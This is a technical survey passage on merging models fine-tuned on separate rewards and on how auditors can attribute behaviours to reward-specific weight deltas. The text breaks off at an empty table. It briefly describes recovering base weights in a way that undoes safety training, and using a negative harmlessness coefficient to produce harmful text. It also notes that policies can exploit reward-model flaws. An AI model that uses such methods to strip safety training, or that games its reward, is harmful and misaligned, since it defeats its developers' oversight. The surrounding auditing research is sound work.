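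| Reward 1 favours | Reward 2 favours | Probability of A in the two separate models | Log-odds of A in the mixture | Probability of A in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A by 2 | B by 1 | 0.88 and 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| A by 1 | neither | 0.73 and 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| A by 10 | B by 9 | above 0.999 and below 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. The auditor cannot use the mixture to distinguish a mild preference in one reward from a strong conflict between two.

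Testing more answers doesn't help, because k answers to a prompt give her only k − 1 reward gaps from the mixture, while the two separate rewards have 2(k − 1). She needs other information. For instance, if she knows that one reward just counts words, she can calculate that reward and subtract it.

In a rewarded soup, the sum is only approximate, because averaging weights exactly matches averaging log-probabilities only in special cases, and a true average may miss the ideal policy altogether. The difference between averaging weights and mixing log-probabilities is obvious with extreme coefficients. Shi and colleagues gave a coefficient of 5 to a model trained for helpfulness and −4 to one trained for harmlessness. Mixing their log-probabilities produced readable, harmful text, which suggests that the harmlessness model's log-ratio, with its sign reversed, worked as a reward for harm. Averaging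 their weights with the same coefficients produced one word over and over.

### Many pairs of deltas, one merged model

The errors of weight averaging can't identify the models that were averaged, because different deltas can have the same average, as in the earlier example with a single weight. In a model with three weights, the deltas (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1) average to (1, 1, 1). So do (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). From the same shared start, both pairs give exactly the same network, so no test on that network can show which pair was used. This argument is exact, unlike the one about log-probabilities, and it applies however non-linear the network is.

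For a model with seven billion weights, the auditor can freely choose seven billion numbers. Most choices would not resemble anything that training produces, and she could rule them out if she knew what real deltas look like.

Knowing that both deltas are low-rank adapters narrows the set of possible answers but still leaves infinitely many. For example, two adapters of rank 8 usually add up to a matrix of rank 16. The auditor can factor that matrix into sixteen pieces of rank 1 and assign eight to each reward, which gives two valid adapters. She can also mix the pieces to factor the same matrix differently, which gives another valid pair.

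### What side information restores

If the developer has kept the original deltas but lost the coefficients, the auditor can calculate them. Put the deltas side by side as the columns of a matrix T and call the merged delta m. Least squares chooses the coefficients that bring the weighted sum closest to m:

λ = (TᵀT)⁻¹Tᵀm

For deltas (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1) and a merged delta m of (1, 1, 1), the coefficients are one half each. A real model has billions of weights, but the fit has only a few coefficients, so it also tests whether the merge is a combination of the known deltas. If the best combination misses m by more than rounding error, the merge included another model, or somebody changed the merged model afterwards. The coefficients are hard to determine when two rewards produced almost parallel deltas, since many pairs of coefficients then fit about equally well.

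An auditor can also recover the ingredients from several merges with known coefficients. Suppose a developer publishes the equal mixture, with delta (1, 1, 1), and another with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2, whose delta is (1.6, 0.4, 1). This gives two equations for the two unknowns at each weight. The auditor subtracts 0.4 times the equal mixture from the other one, divides by 0.6 and recovers the first ingredient's delta, (2, 0, 1). A developer who lets users download the model at any setting of λ has therefore in effect published the ingredients. Recovery is less accurate when the settings are close together, because rounding errors are magnified. With 0.52 instead of 0.8, the auditor would divide by 0.04, which multiplies rounding errors in the second merge by 25 instead of 1.7.

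Some merging methods keep side information on purpose. Some store a mask for each model. Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *Towards Reversible Model Merging For Low-rank Weights*, store a small set of basis vectors and rebuild each adapter as a weighted sum of them. They do this separately for each row or column of the adapter matrices. For n adapters of rank r and a basis of p vectors, each row or column needs p(r + n) numbers instead of rn. With fifty adapters of rank 16 and a basis of four, that is 264 numbers instead of 800, but the rebuilt adapters contain some error. For a soup of two rewards, the developer might as well keep the adapters, because a basis of two would need 36 numbers where the adapters themselves need 32.

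Two other papers describe merging as reversible, but both rely on information from outside the merged weights. *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* (2026) rebuilds a specialist by scaling and shifting the merged weights, but it derives these corrections from the coefficients and the other specialists' weights. It also chooses which specialist to rebuild by identifying the task an input belongs to. This step would fail if two models were trained with different rewards on the same news articles, because the input wouldn't indicate which model to rebuild.

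*HR-Merge* (2026) reports that the accuracy lost in merging eight image classifiers is "not erased". For each task, it takes the residual, the part of the original delta that the merge left out, and adds back the largest 10% of it, which recovers the lost accuracy. But computing the residual requires the original delta, so someone who has only the merged file cannot recover the information this way.

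### Recovering the shared start

The readout and the calculation of deltas both require the shared start, which a developer may not have published. Someone who has two true averages and knows their coefficients can recover the finished models θ₁ and θ₂, but not the shared start, because it cancels out of every true average.

*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) solves a related problem, which is to recover the weights of an unpublished model from several separately fine-tuned versions of it. Each version has a low-rank adapter already added into its weights. Without further assumptions, the original weights can't be determined, because any candidate fits if its differences from the fine-tuned weights are treated as the changes made by fine-tuning. The rank limit makes the problem solvable. The method looks for one matrix W such that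 every fine-tuned matrix is W plus a change of rank at most r.

Their algorithm starts with the average of the finished matrices as its estimate of W. It subtracts this estimate from each matrix and keeps only the r strongest components of each difference as the estimated adapters. It then subtracts each estimated adapter from its finished matrix, averages the results to get a better estimate of W, and repeats. Five models were enough for an image classifier and for the image generator Stable Diffusion. For the language model Mistral-7B, they used twelve models fine-tuned on example answers and eight trained with direct preference optimisation. The typical squared error for the preference-trained models was around 10⁻²², compared with 10⁻¹¹ for plain averaging. Recovering the starting weights of a Mistral-7B model took less than five minutes.

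Horwitz and colleagues present this as a security flaw, because it undoes safety training. An auditor who lacks the shared starting model could use the same method to recover it, then subtract its weights from those of each fine-tuned model to get the deltas. But she would need enough separately adapted models, and a soup of two or three rewards has fewer than Horwitz and colleagues used. Several merges of the same two adapters would not make up the difference, because they all lie on the line between θ₁ and θ₂, so θ₁ would fit as the common start just as well as the real one. Horwitz and colleagues leave fully fine-tuned models, whose deltas have no rank limit, to future work.

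### When the deltas interact

Even an auditor who has everything may find it hard to say how much each reward contributed to a behaviour. When log-probabilities are mixed, each reward-specific model adds μᵢ times its log-ratio, so the gap between a summary that mentions arrests and one that doesn't divides exactly into a share for each reward. Averaged weights can't be divided this way, because one delta can change the effect of another. *HR-Merge* found this in image classifiers, where adding back one task's residual lowered the accuracy on other tasks.

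Suppose that 10% of the shared start's summaries mention arrests. Adding the completeness delta, at the coefficient that the merge uses, raises the share to 30%. Adding the faithfulness delta alone raises it to 20%, and adding both raises it to 70%. If the auditor removes the completeness delta from the merged model, the share falls from 70% to 20%, a drop of 50 points. If she removes the faithfulness delta first, removing the completeness delta afterwards takes the share from 30% to 10%, a drop of only 20. Both measurements are correct. (Removing a delta here means setting its coefficient to zero. If she also raised the other coefficient to keep the sum at one, she would be changing two things at once.)

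The usual compromise is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, which averages a delta's effect over every order of removal. It assigns 35 points to the completeness delta and 25 to the faithfulness delta, which add up to the full rise of 60. The calculation takes four models for two deltas and 2ᴺ models for N deltas. Five rewards therefore require 32 models, which is still practical when making a model requires no training.

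But the average hides how the deltas interact. Separately, they raise the share by 20 and 10 points, so 30 of the 60 points appear only when both are present. The Shapley value gives each delta half of these by convention, and no experiment could show that 15 are attributable to one of them. If instead each delta alone raises the share to 70% and both together also give 70%, removing either one from the merge changes nothing, so an auditor who only tried removals would conclude that neither matters. She should report the effect of each delta alone and in the presence of the other, as well as the average.

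Part of the disagreement can come from the choice of scale. In log-odds, the completeness delta adds 1.35 by itself and 2.23 after the faithfulness delta, a ratio of about 1.7 instead of 2.5. Even if the deltas' effects on the logits added up, as they approximately do near the shared start, the order could still affect how many percentage points each delta adds.

### Is a merge without its deltas any better than scalarised training?

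Rame and colleagues argue that choosing the trade-off after training improves transparency. This is fair for the trade-off itself, since a user can see what each setting of λ does before choosing one, but it gives little reason to think that anyone can later trace a behaviour to a reward. A sceptic could argue that, without the deltas, an auditor could trace behaviours no better in a merged model than in a scalarised one.

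If she has only the final weights and the shared starting weights, the sceptic is right. She has one delta in either case, and from the log-ratio she can recover the weighted sum of the rewards but not the individual rewards. In the ideal case, the two models have identical policies. She may be slightly worse off with a rewarded soup, since the sum she recovers from it is only approximate.

The argument fails once the auditor has any side information. The soup's deltas did exist, so she can recover them with a surviving copy of one of them or a second merge with known coefficients. If she suspects that a particular public adapter went into the merge, she can also use least squares to check whether a weighted sum of it and the other suspected ingredients matches the merged delta. A scalarised model has no such ingredients to look for. She could train new reward-specific models if the reward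 models and training data survive, but those would show how each reward can change the shared starting model, not what it did in the original run.

Scalarised training reveals more if the developer kept several runs. With the rewards that favour A by 2 and B by 1, a run with equal reward weights gives a log-ratio gap of 0.5, and a run with reward weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 1.4. Two equations again determine two unknowns, so the auditor can recover the gaps of 2 and −1 without any reward-specific model, provided both runs came close to their optimum. Applying the same method to the model weights is less reliable. It would recover each reward's own delta only if the trained model weights moved in a straight line, at a constant rate, as the developer shifted emphasis from one reward to the other. Even with quadratic rewards, this fails when one reward is more sharply curved than the other.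 The auditor could then tell which reward favours including the arrests in a summary, but she couldn't reliably remove that reward's delta to see whether the arrests disappear.

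## Experiments that average models trained on separate rewards

In theory, averaging weights can lose reward, but the theory doesn't give the size of the loss for a real language model. To measure it, researchers plot each model as a point, with its average score on one reward along each axis. The merged models at different values of λ form one front, and scalarised runs with different reward weights form another for comparison.

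### The first fronts for language models

Rame and colleagues drew such fronts for LLaMA-7B on five tasks. The model summarised Reuters stories and Reddit posts, answered Stack Exchange questions, wrote film reviews and served as a general assistant. All runs used PPO with LoRA adapters. Each task had two reward models, and a further test of the assistant used four.

In each two-reward task, the merged models scored above the straight line between the scores of the two models trained on a single reward, as linear mode connectivity requires. The front formed by the merged models' scores also passed through the score of a model trained on the average of the two rewards.

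For the two summarisation tasks, Rame and colleagues trained scalarised models at several other reward weights to compare whole fronts. They measured hypervolume, here the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On Reuters news, the rewarded soup scored 0.367 and the scalarised runs 0.340, so the soup's area was about 8% larger. On Reddit, the soup scored 1.176 and the scalarised runs 1.186, so the soup's area was less than 1% smaller. PPO results vary from run to run, and gaps this small between single sets of runs are not enough to tell which method is better. Still, the soup needed only two training runs to get results close to those of a whole series of scalarised runs.

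Some of the tasks were easy tests of weight averaging because their rewards were similar. The film review task reused the two similar answer-quality models from the Stack Exchange task. The four reward models for the assistant task also scored general answer quality, and three of them were versions of one network, DeBERTa. An equal average of the four specialists traded off all four scores well, but training on such similar rewards is unlikely to move the weights in very different directions. Only the summarisation tasks traded off two clearly different qualities. The outputs were also short, between 16 and 32 tokens, which probably explains why some of the Malawi summaries break off mid-sentence. Small differences between averaging weights and averaging predictions could add up over a long answer, and this experiment could not have detected that.

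In theory, the best coefficients for the merge may differ from the user's preferences. Rame and colleagues tested this on an image-captioning model with two rewards, BLEU-1 and ROUGE, which both measure word overlap with captions written by people. Using the preferences as coefficients came close to the best result that any coefficients could give. However, the two rewards are similar, so their curvatures may be too, and using the preferences should work well when the curvatures are similar.

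### Longer training and less similar rewards

The approximations behind averaging get worse as the weights move apart, so longer training might make the merged model worse. Rame and colleagues doubled the training, from two epochs to four for news summaries and from six to twelve for captions, and the fronts stayed good. They conclude that a shared pre-trained start is the only condition for connectivity, but the test is too limited to show this. The error may still be small at twice a short distance, and training a hundred times as long might give a different result.

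The similarity of the rewards had a clearer effect, although the evidence comes from image models. With BLEU-4 and ROUGE, which reward similar captions, the rewarded soup's front lay well above the scalarised one. Training on METEOR, which also accepts synonyms, lowered the other scores, and scalarised training beat the soup when METEOR was one of the two rewards. In an image generator, averaging beat scalarised training when both rewards scored beauty, but results got worse when the researchers added a reward for explicit content, which conflicted with image quality. These results agree with the theoretical bound.

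In one of these experiments, merging the models was little better than not fine-tuning at all. The model had to draw a box around an object described in words, and the three rewards were its accuracy on small, medium and large objects. Training for small objects made it worse at large ones. An equal average of the three specialised models was about as accurate as the model they started from, and so was a model produced by scalarised training. Fine-tuning therefore helped users who cared only about small objects, but those who cared about all sizes could have kept the original model.

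*LEMUR* reports a failed interpolation between two running policies whose teachers had nearly the same preferences, so similar rewards are not enough for interpolation to work. Interpolation can work on control tasks, as Rame and colleagues showed with a risky and a cautious policy for a simulated humanoid, although training on an equally weighted sum of the two rewards did slightly better.

The more likely explanation is that *LEMUR*'s policies had to learn more after they separated. They learned to control the robot starting from shared initial weights, whereas a language model can already write summaries when reward training begins. The KL penalty also discourages large changes in the language model's output, and a low-rank adapter limits the directions in which its weights can move. *LEMUR*'s result is therefore weak evidence against averaging language models after brief fine-tuning.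 It may be more relevant to long reinforcement learning runs that teach a model new skills. None of the experiments described here tested such runs with separate rewards.

### Mixing predictions instead of weights

In the captioning experiment, averaging the two models' predictions gave better scores than averaging their weights, but took twice the computation. Shi and colleagues made the same comparison for language models, using multi-objective decoding, their method of mixing logits.

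Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on conversations with an assistant, then used PPO to train separate copies for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. When the three objectives counted equally, mixing the copies' predictions achieved 12.8% more overall reward than averaging their weights. Mixing predictions also produced better Pareto fronts for each pair of objectives. Scalarised training still did better for harmlessness and humour.

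The percentage is hard to interpret. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, so adding ten points to every score would make the percentage much smaller without changing how the model ranks responses. *Bone Soups* compared both methods separately, with the same base model and the same kind of assistant task, and found almost no difference. It measured hypervolume from the opposite side, so higher is better. For helpfulness and harmlessness, mixing predictions scored 1.08 and averaging weights scored 1.06. For helpfulness and humour, the scores were 1.09 and 1.12. The advantage of mixing predictions seems to depend on the training runs, and it may be larger with three objectives than with two.

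Every extra objective adds another model to run for each token. If the specialists are low-rank adapters, they can share one copy of the large matrices, which saves memory but not computation. However, the models only have to share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Shi and colleagues combined models with 13 billion and 7 billion weights this way, which weight averaging cannot do because the models differ in size.

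### Mixing the rewards before training

Most of the later work tries to improve the front while keeping a single final model. Personalized Soups (Jang and colleagues, 2023) also uses the standard recipe. According to *Bone Soups*, it trains one model per objective and merges them with the user's preferences as coefficients. *Bone Soups* changes both steps. Each of its models, called backbones, is trained on all the rewards, with a larger weight, β, on one of them. With two rewards and β = 0.6, one backbone trains on 0.6R₁ + 0.4R₂ and the other on 0.4R₁ + 0.6R₂.

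The coefficients then have to undo this mixing. Put the reward weights of the backbones into the columns of a matrix B. The coefficients for a user with preferences μ are

λ = B⁻¹μ

A user who wants 60% of R₁ and 40% of R₂ gets the first backbone. A user who wants only R₁ gets coefficients of 3 and −2, because 3 × (0.6, 0.4) − 2 × (0.4, 0.6) = (1, 0). The merged model then lies outside the line segment between the two backbones. With β at 0.51, the coefficients would be 25.5 and −24.5, which would magnify any noise in the training runs by the same factors. *Bone Soups* warns against a small β, on the grounds that backbones with nearly the same abilities connect poorly and give the user less control. It chooses among 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by running a fifth of the training with each.

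The resulting hypervolumes, where higher is better, favour the new recipe on all six pairs of objectives:

| Objectives | Base model | Rewarded soup | Bone soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Llama-2-7B | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | Llama-2-7B | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | Llama-2-7B | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Factuality and relevance | T5-large | 0.28 | 0.35 |
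| Completeness and relevance | T5-large | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Factuality and completeness | T5-large | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The lead held when the researchers repeated the question-answering runs with three random seeds. They also tried eight other ways of mixing three rewards, all of which ranked above the rewarded soup. With three objectives, scalarised training beat the rewarded soup across the front, a worse result for plain averaging than any Rame and colleagues report for text.

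The reason the bone soups won is less clear. In theory, mixed training puts the backbones closer to the best compromise, but the runs on single rewards also went badly. When the model trained on factuality alone, its KL divergence from the starting model rose quickly and training had to stop early. A model trained on a mixture dominated by factuality was steadier and ended up with a higher factuality score than the factuality specialist. This can't happen in the quadratic theory, where each specialist maximizes its own reward. Some of the lead therefore comes from comparing against weak specialists, and better-trained ones might have narrowed it.

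*Bone Soups* also scales up the merged delta by 10% to 50%, choosing the amount on validation data, and reports that this improved the front for helpfulness and harmlessness. The coefficients then sum to more than one, the same change that resolved the three-answer counterexample of Shi and colleagues. This step doesn't depend on mixed rewards, so a developer could apply it to an ordinary rewarded soup.

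The matched coefficients matter as much as the backbones. When the researchers used the preferences directly as the coefficients for merging the factuality and completeness backbones, the result was worse than a plain rewarded soup.

### Merging repeatedly during training

Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, keep one reward per model but don't let the models drift apart for long. All the specialists train for m steps, the algorithm averages their weights, and every specialist continues from the average. If m equals the full length of training, there is only one merge, at the end, and the method is a rewarded soup. If m is 1, it becomes scalarised training. Starting from shared weights ρ, a gradient step of size η on the loss Lᵢ gives ρ − η∇Lᵢ, and averaging these results gives

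Σ λᵢ(ρ − η∇Lᵢ) = ρ − η Σ λᵢ∇Lᵢ

which is one step on the weighted sum of the losses. The two older methods are thus the ends of a scale, and m sets the position between them.

In their text experiment, Ghari and colleagues used three reward models, one for faithfulness and two for general quality, to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. They trained for 160 steps and merged the models every 40 steps. The table gives scores rescaled from 0 to 1, and the overall average includes ROUGE as well as the three rewards.

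| Method | Faithfulness | Summary quality | Answer quality | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalarised training | 0.653 | 0.578 | 0.386 | 0.453 |
| Rewarded soup | 0.673 | 0.581 | 0.430 | 0.473 |
| Merging every 40 steps | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.440 | 0.485 |

The differences are small but all in the same direction, and the rewarded soup beat scalarised training here. Small GPT-2 models that generate molecules and DNA sequences gave similar results. For molecules, the average reward was 1.31 with the rewarded soup and 1.40 with repeated merging. For DNA, it was 0.567 with the rewarded soup and 0.593 with repeated merging. Repeated merging also made the three scores for molecules less even.

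All these experiments gave the objectives equal weight, so they compare single trade-offs rather than whole Pareto fronts. This matters because repeated merging is less flexible than rewarded soups. A user can still change the coefficients of the last merge, but the earlier merges fixed a trade-off for the first 120 steps, so someone with very different preferences would need a new training run.

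### Mixing predictions during training as well

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, return to mixing predictions but use a single set of weights. For each reward, their method, PRISM, trains a prefix, which is a short sequence of vectors that accompanies the prompt. It also trains one more prefix to produce answers that fail on at least one reward. For each token, the model runs once per prefix. PRISM then sums the logits from the reward prefixes, weighted by the user's coefficients, and subtracts a multiple of the logits from the failure prefix.

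PRISM generates its training samples with this same mixture, so the prefixes are trained on text similar to the finished system's output. Training each reward prefix also updates the shared weights, while training the failure prefix updates only that prefix.

Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with three ways of combining rewards in GRPO-style training, on models of about 1.5 to 3 billion weights. Its largest lead was on science questions with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, where it scored 62.7 overall and the best alternative scored 45.0. Most of that lead came from formatting. On GPQA, the harder of the two question sets, 81% of PRISM's answers had the required format and 33% were correct, compared with 28% and 31% for the best alternative. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper reports a lead of 8.0 points, but this seems to include an arithmetic error. The paper gives PRISM's GPQA average as 58.45, but the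 three percentages it should summarise average 47.6. Using 47.6 reduces the lead to about 2.6 points. The lead for Qwen2.5-3B is 0.6 points.

PRISM was tested for helpfulness and safety with Qwen2.5-3B. It scored an average of 3.41 against 3.26 on Alpaca prompts, 3.65 against 3.53 on HH-RLHF and 5.61 against 5.57 on PKU-SafeRLHF. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF are public collections of prompts and answers for safety training. Liang and colleagues did not test weight averaging. They class model merging with the methods that combine preferences before the policy update, but a rewarded soup doesn't work that way. PRISM's results are therefore evidence against summing rewards during training, but they don't show that PRISM beats a soup.

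The methods differ in when the objectives meet and in what the developer still has for each reward afterwards:

| Method | When the objectives mix | What exists for each reward |
|---|---|---|
| Scalarised training | Before training, in the reward | Nothing separate |
| Bone soup | Before training, in the rewards, and again afterwards, in the weights | A delta that one reward dominates |
| Iterative rewarded soup | Every m steps, in the weights | Several short deltas, if the developer saves them |
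| PRISM | During training and at generation, in the predictions, with shared weights | A prefix |
| Rewarded soup | After training, in the weights | A delta |
| Multi-objective decoding | Only at generation, in the predictions | A complete model |

### Do better fronts cost separate deltas?

Bone soups and iterative rewarded soups both outperform plain rewarded soups, and both mix the rewards before the final averaging. This suggests that a developer who wants a better Pareto front must accept weight deltas that make it harder to tell what each reward changed. None of these papers tests how well an auditor could tell the deltas apart, so that can only be inferred from how the methods work.

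The loss for bone soups is easy to estimate in an idealised case where separate training produces two perpendicular deltas of equal length, τ₁ and τ₂, and training on a mixture of rewards produces the same mixture of deltas. With β = 0.6, the backbones' deltas would be 0.6τ₁ + 0.4τ₂ and 0.4τ₁ + 0.6τ₂. Their cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones, would be 0.92. At β = 0.8 it would be 0.47. If an auditor added one of these deltas to the shared starting model, both rewards would rise, so she could not tell from this test which reward had caused a new habit.

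In the same idealised case, she can recover the missing delta using the coefficients that serve a user who wants only R₁, since 3 × (0.6τ₁ + 0.4τ₂) − 2 × (0.4τ₁ + 0.6τ₂) = τ₁. But real training may not mix deltas this neatly, and the reconstruction magnifies errors. A developer who expects to need the record would do better to train the single-reward models too, although these would not show what happened inside the backbones.

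Repeated merging keeps more if the developer saves the specialists before each merge. In the Reddit experiment, that would give twelve short deltas, one for each of three rewards in each of four rounds. If the developer also records the merging coefficients, the weighted sum of these deltas is exactly the final change in the weights. Each first-round delta comes from training on a single reward. Later specialists start from weights that every reward has already changed, so a habit that appears in a third-round faithfulness delta may depend on what the model learned from the other rewards earlier. If the developer keeps only the last set of specialists and subtracts the original shared weights, each delta contains all of the first three merges and only 40 steps of training on its own reward.

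Other results suggest that a better front does not always require giving up separation. Multi-objective decoding keeps every specialist intact, and it improved on averaging in Shi and colleagues' experiments, so extra computation can sometimes improve the front with no loss of separation. Liang and colleagues also found that separation can help: when they replaced the reward-specific prefixes with a single shared one, overall accuracy in calling software tools fell from 53.5% to 52.6% on one measure and from 36.2% to 34.4% on another. If steadier training explains much of the bone soups' lead, better PPO runs on single rewards might achieve some of the same improvement while keeping the deltas separate. The trade-off is most plausible for developers who need a single set of weights and whose rewards conflict strongly.

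### What a reward score can hide

Most of these fronts plot scores from reward models, often the same ones used to train the policies. If a policy exploits a flaw in a reward model, its score rises and the front looks better. Averaging might weaken the exploit, because only one of the specialists has learned it, or the merged model might keep it. If the merged model scores lower, we can't tell from the score alone whether it lost an exploit or real quality.

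Researchers supplemented the reward scores with other checks. Rame and colleagues measured how predictable the merged models' news summaries were to other language models, and the values fell between those of the two specialists. This makes garbled text unlikely, but a fluent summary can still be wrong. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that higher rewards alone are not enough to justify a method. Their method picks each token directly and does not sample from a policy, so they could not measure the KL divergence of their mixture from the starting model and printed example answers instead. Ghari and colleagues included ROUGE in their average. *Bone Soups* used GPT-4 to compare answers on factuality and relevance. These comparisons also favored the bone soups over the rewarded soups, but the paper reports no human evaluation.

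The axis labels can be misleading even when no model has exploited its reward. In the Malawi example, the summaries generally became shorter as λ moved from completeness to faithfulness. A longer summary has room for more facts and more mistakes, so a model that only learned to vary the length of its summaries could produce a similar front. Researchers would have to compare summaries of equal length to find out whether λ controls anything besides length, preferably with people checking the summaries against the article.

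## Experiments that add, remove or subtract one weight change

An auditor can test whether a delta causes a behaviour by changing only that delta. She can add it to the shared start, remove it from a merged model by setting its coefficient to zero, or subtract it from the shared start with a negative coefficient. Removing the completeness delta from a merge shows what it contributes alongside the other deltas. Subtracting it from the shared start tests whether the start's own behaviour depends on the weights that completeness training changed. In every case she also has to check what else changed, because a behaviour can disappear when the model has stopped working.

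### Subtracting a delta from the shared start

In their toxicity experiment, Ilharco and colleagues generated a thousand texts from each version of GPT-2 Large and counted the toxic ones with an automatic classifier. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

| Change to GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
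| Fine-tuning on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Subtracting the toxic delta | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Adding a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the toxic comments less probable. It has the best toxicity score in the table, but the resulting model's perplexity is so high that it can no longer write coherent text. Subtracting the weight change removed most of the toxicity and raised perplexity by only half a point.

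A delta trained on toxic comments must also contain some of the general style of online comments. That style alone can't explain the rise to 57%, because fine-tuning on non-toxic comments from the same collection lowered the toxic share.

Ilharco and colleagues repeated the subtraction on CLIP, with one delta for each of eight image classification tasks. In the largest version, average accuracy on the task they wanted to remove fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector with the same size in each layer also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%, but left average accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9%. In the two smaller versions, subtraction lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points more than the random vector did.

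### What else goes

A larger language model, Llama-2-7B, lost more of its other abilities when a delta for toxic text was subtracted from it (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025, *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*). Toxicity fell from 51.4 to 17.3 on the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, but only from 79.1 to 73.1 on ToxiGen. The average score on four unrelated tests dropped from 35.9 to 31.5. Scores fell from 39.0 to 30.1 on a set of reasoning problems and from 41.7 to 37.8 on general knowledge, but school mathematics was unaffected, so testing only mathematics would have missed the damage.

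Damirchi and colleagues blame the part of the toxic delta that it shares with other deltas. To find this part, they take seven other fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B from a public repository, trained on material such as physics books and instruction datasets. For each weight matrix, they compute the directions in which each delta can change the layer's output, and look for directions that the deltas share. For two deltas, the product of the two projection matrices has eigenvalues equal to the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions. An eigenvalue of 1 means that a direction belongs to both sets, and 0 means that it belongs to only one. They count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue is above 0.85, which means an angle of less than about 23 degrees. The method works only when each delta covers a limited set of directions, as a low-rank adapter does, because if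 the deltas covered every direction, every direction would count as shared.

They then subtract only what is left of the toxic delta. ToxiGen toxicity falls to 32.1 and RealToxicityPrompts to 5.9, while the control average stays at 34.2 or 34.7, depending on which of two toxicity datasets supplied the delta. So the ordinary toxic delta contained changes that had little to do with toxicity, and subtracting them caused most of the harm to the control scores. The shared part depends on the collection of deltas used to find it, however. The control scores fell fastest when the collection had only two deltas, and held up better as it grew.

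A simple model shows why this matters for rewarded soups. Suppose that any training run on news summaries produces a common change s, whatever the reward, and that reward i adds its own change uᵢ:

τ₁ = s + u₁
τ₂ = s + u₂

The equal average is then

½τ₁ + ½τ₂ = s + ½u₁ + ½u₂

Averaging halves the changes specific to each reward but keeps the common change, s, at full strength. If s makes the summaries shorter, the merged model's summaries are as short as s alone would make them. Removing the completeness delta would leave ½s + ½u₂, so the summaries would get longer again, and the auditor might conclude that the completeness reward had shortened them, though neither reward did. Removing the faithfulness delta would have the same effect. If a behaviour weakens about equally whichever delta she removes, she therefore has reason to suspect a common change.

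When developers add deltas at full strength instead of averaging them, the change the deltas share accumulates. Damirchi and colleagues added four style deltas to an image generator, three for animation and one for pixel art, each with a coefficient of 1. The pictures got worse and the pixel-art style disappeared. After they removed the shared parts, all four styles were visible. The evidence for this is a set of sample pictures, but it fits the arithmetic, since the three animation deltas probably share a lot.

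### Adding rewards one at a time

All of these deltas came from supervised training. Rame and colleagues used actual rewards in their captioning experiments, but those rewards measured how well short image descriptions matched human captions, so the results are not direct evidence about dialogue. They trained networks on four word-overlap scores (BLEU-1, BLEU-4, ROUGE and METEOR). The starting network had already been optimised for a fifth score, CIDEr, and more training didn't help, so they used that network as the CIDEr specialist.

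They then averaged one to five networks, adding one at a time and using equal coefficients, and scored each average on all five measures. They repeated this with three different first networks. With each added network, the average did well on a wider range of measures, and the average of all five beat the starting network on every measure except CIDEr. This is evidence that the deltas cause improvements in the rewards they were trained on.

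Adding networks to an equal average doesn't isolate the effect of each new delta, because every addition also shrinks the deltas already in the average. Going from one network to two, for example, halves the first delta. The CIDEr specialist's delta is zero, so adding it as the fifth network only lowers the coefficients of the other four from one quarter to one fifth, and any effect of that step comes from scaling. Isolating a new delta would mean keeping the old coefficients fixed, which takes the sum of all the coefficients above one and requires the shared start.

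The same difficulty affects a more surprising result from their image generator. They trained one copy on a beauty score called *ava* and another on a score called *cafe*, which was learned partly from manga. The cafe copy scored poorly on ava, but a mixture with 10% or 20% of the cafe copy scored higher on ava than the ava copy alone. Perhaps the cafe delta contains something that raises the ava score when the ava delta is also present. Or perhaps the ava training went slightly too far, and the mixture improved because it kept only 80% or 90% of the ava delta. Testing a model with 80% of the ava delta and none of the cafe delta would distinguish these explanations.

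Even if adding a delta clearly improves performance on a task, the delta's label may be wrong. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models on four language-understanding tasks, then found 427 compatible models in a public repository. For each task, they added the delta of whichever model helped most on held-out data, and average accuracy rose from 78.1% to 78.6%. The gain is small, and the best of 427 candidates might be expected to help a little. But other people had trained these models for their own purposes, so an auditor who found that adding an unlabelled delta improved paraphrase detection couldn't conclude that somebody had trained it for paraphrase detection.

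### Coefficients below zero

Rame and colleagues also tried the opposite operation on the captioning networks. Their formula (1 − λ)·θ₁ + λ·θ₂ still works when λ is outside the range from 0 to 1. At λ = −0.2 it gives

θ₀ + 1.2τ₁ − 0.2τ₂

so the network gets a small dose of negative ROUGE training and an extra dose of BLEU-1. Besides lowering a reward on purpose, they write, such editing can "force the removal of some behaviours". That goes further than the experiment. BLEU rewards precision and ROUGE rewards recall, and as the paper itself points out, shorter descriptions can raise BLEU while lowering ROUGE. The edit may have done no more than shorten the captions. And since it changes two coefficients at once, the lower ROUGE score may not be due to the subtraction at all.

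Shi and colleagues pushed the coefficients much further, with two copies of Alpaca-7B that they had trained on people's preferences, one for better answers and one for safer answers. These are the models whose averaged weights produced a single repeated word at coefficients of 5 and −4. Mixing their predictions at the same settings still produced readable text, and the scores followed the coefficients for most of the way:

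| Coefficients (better, safer) | Harmlessness | Total fall in harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
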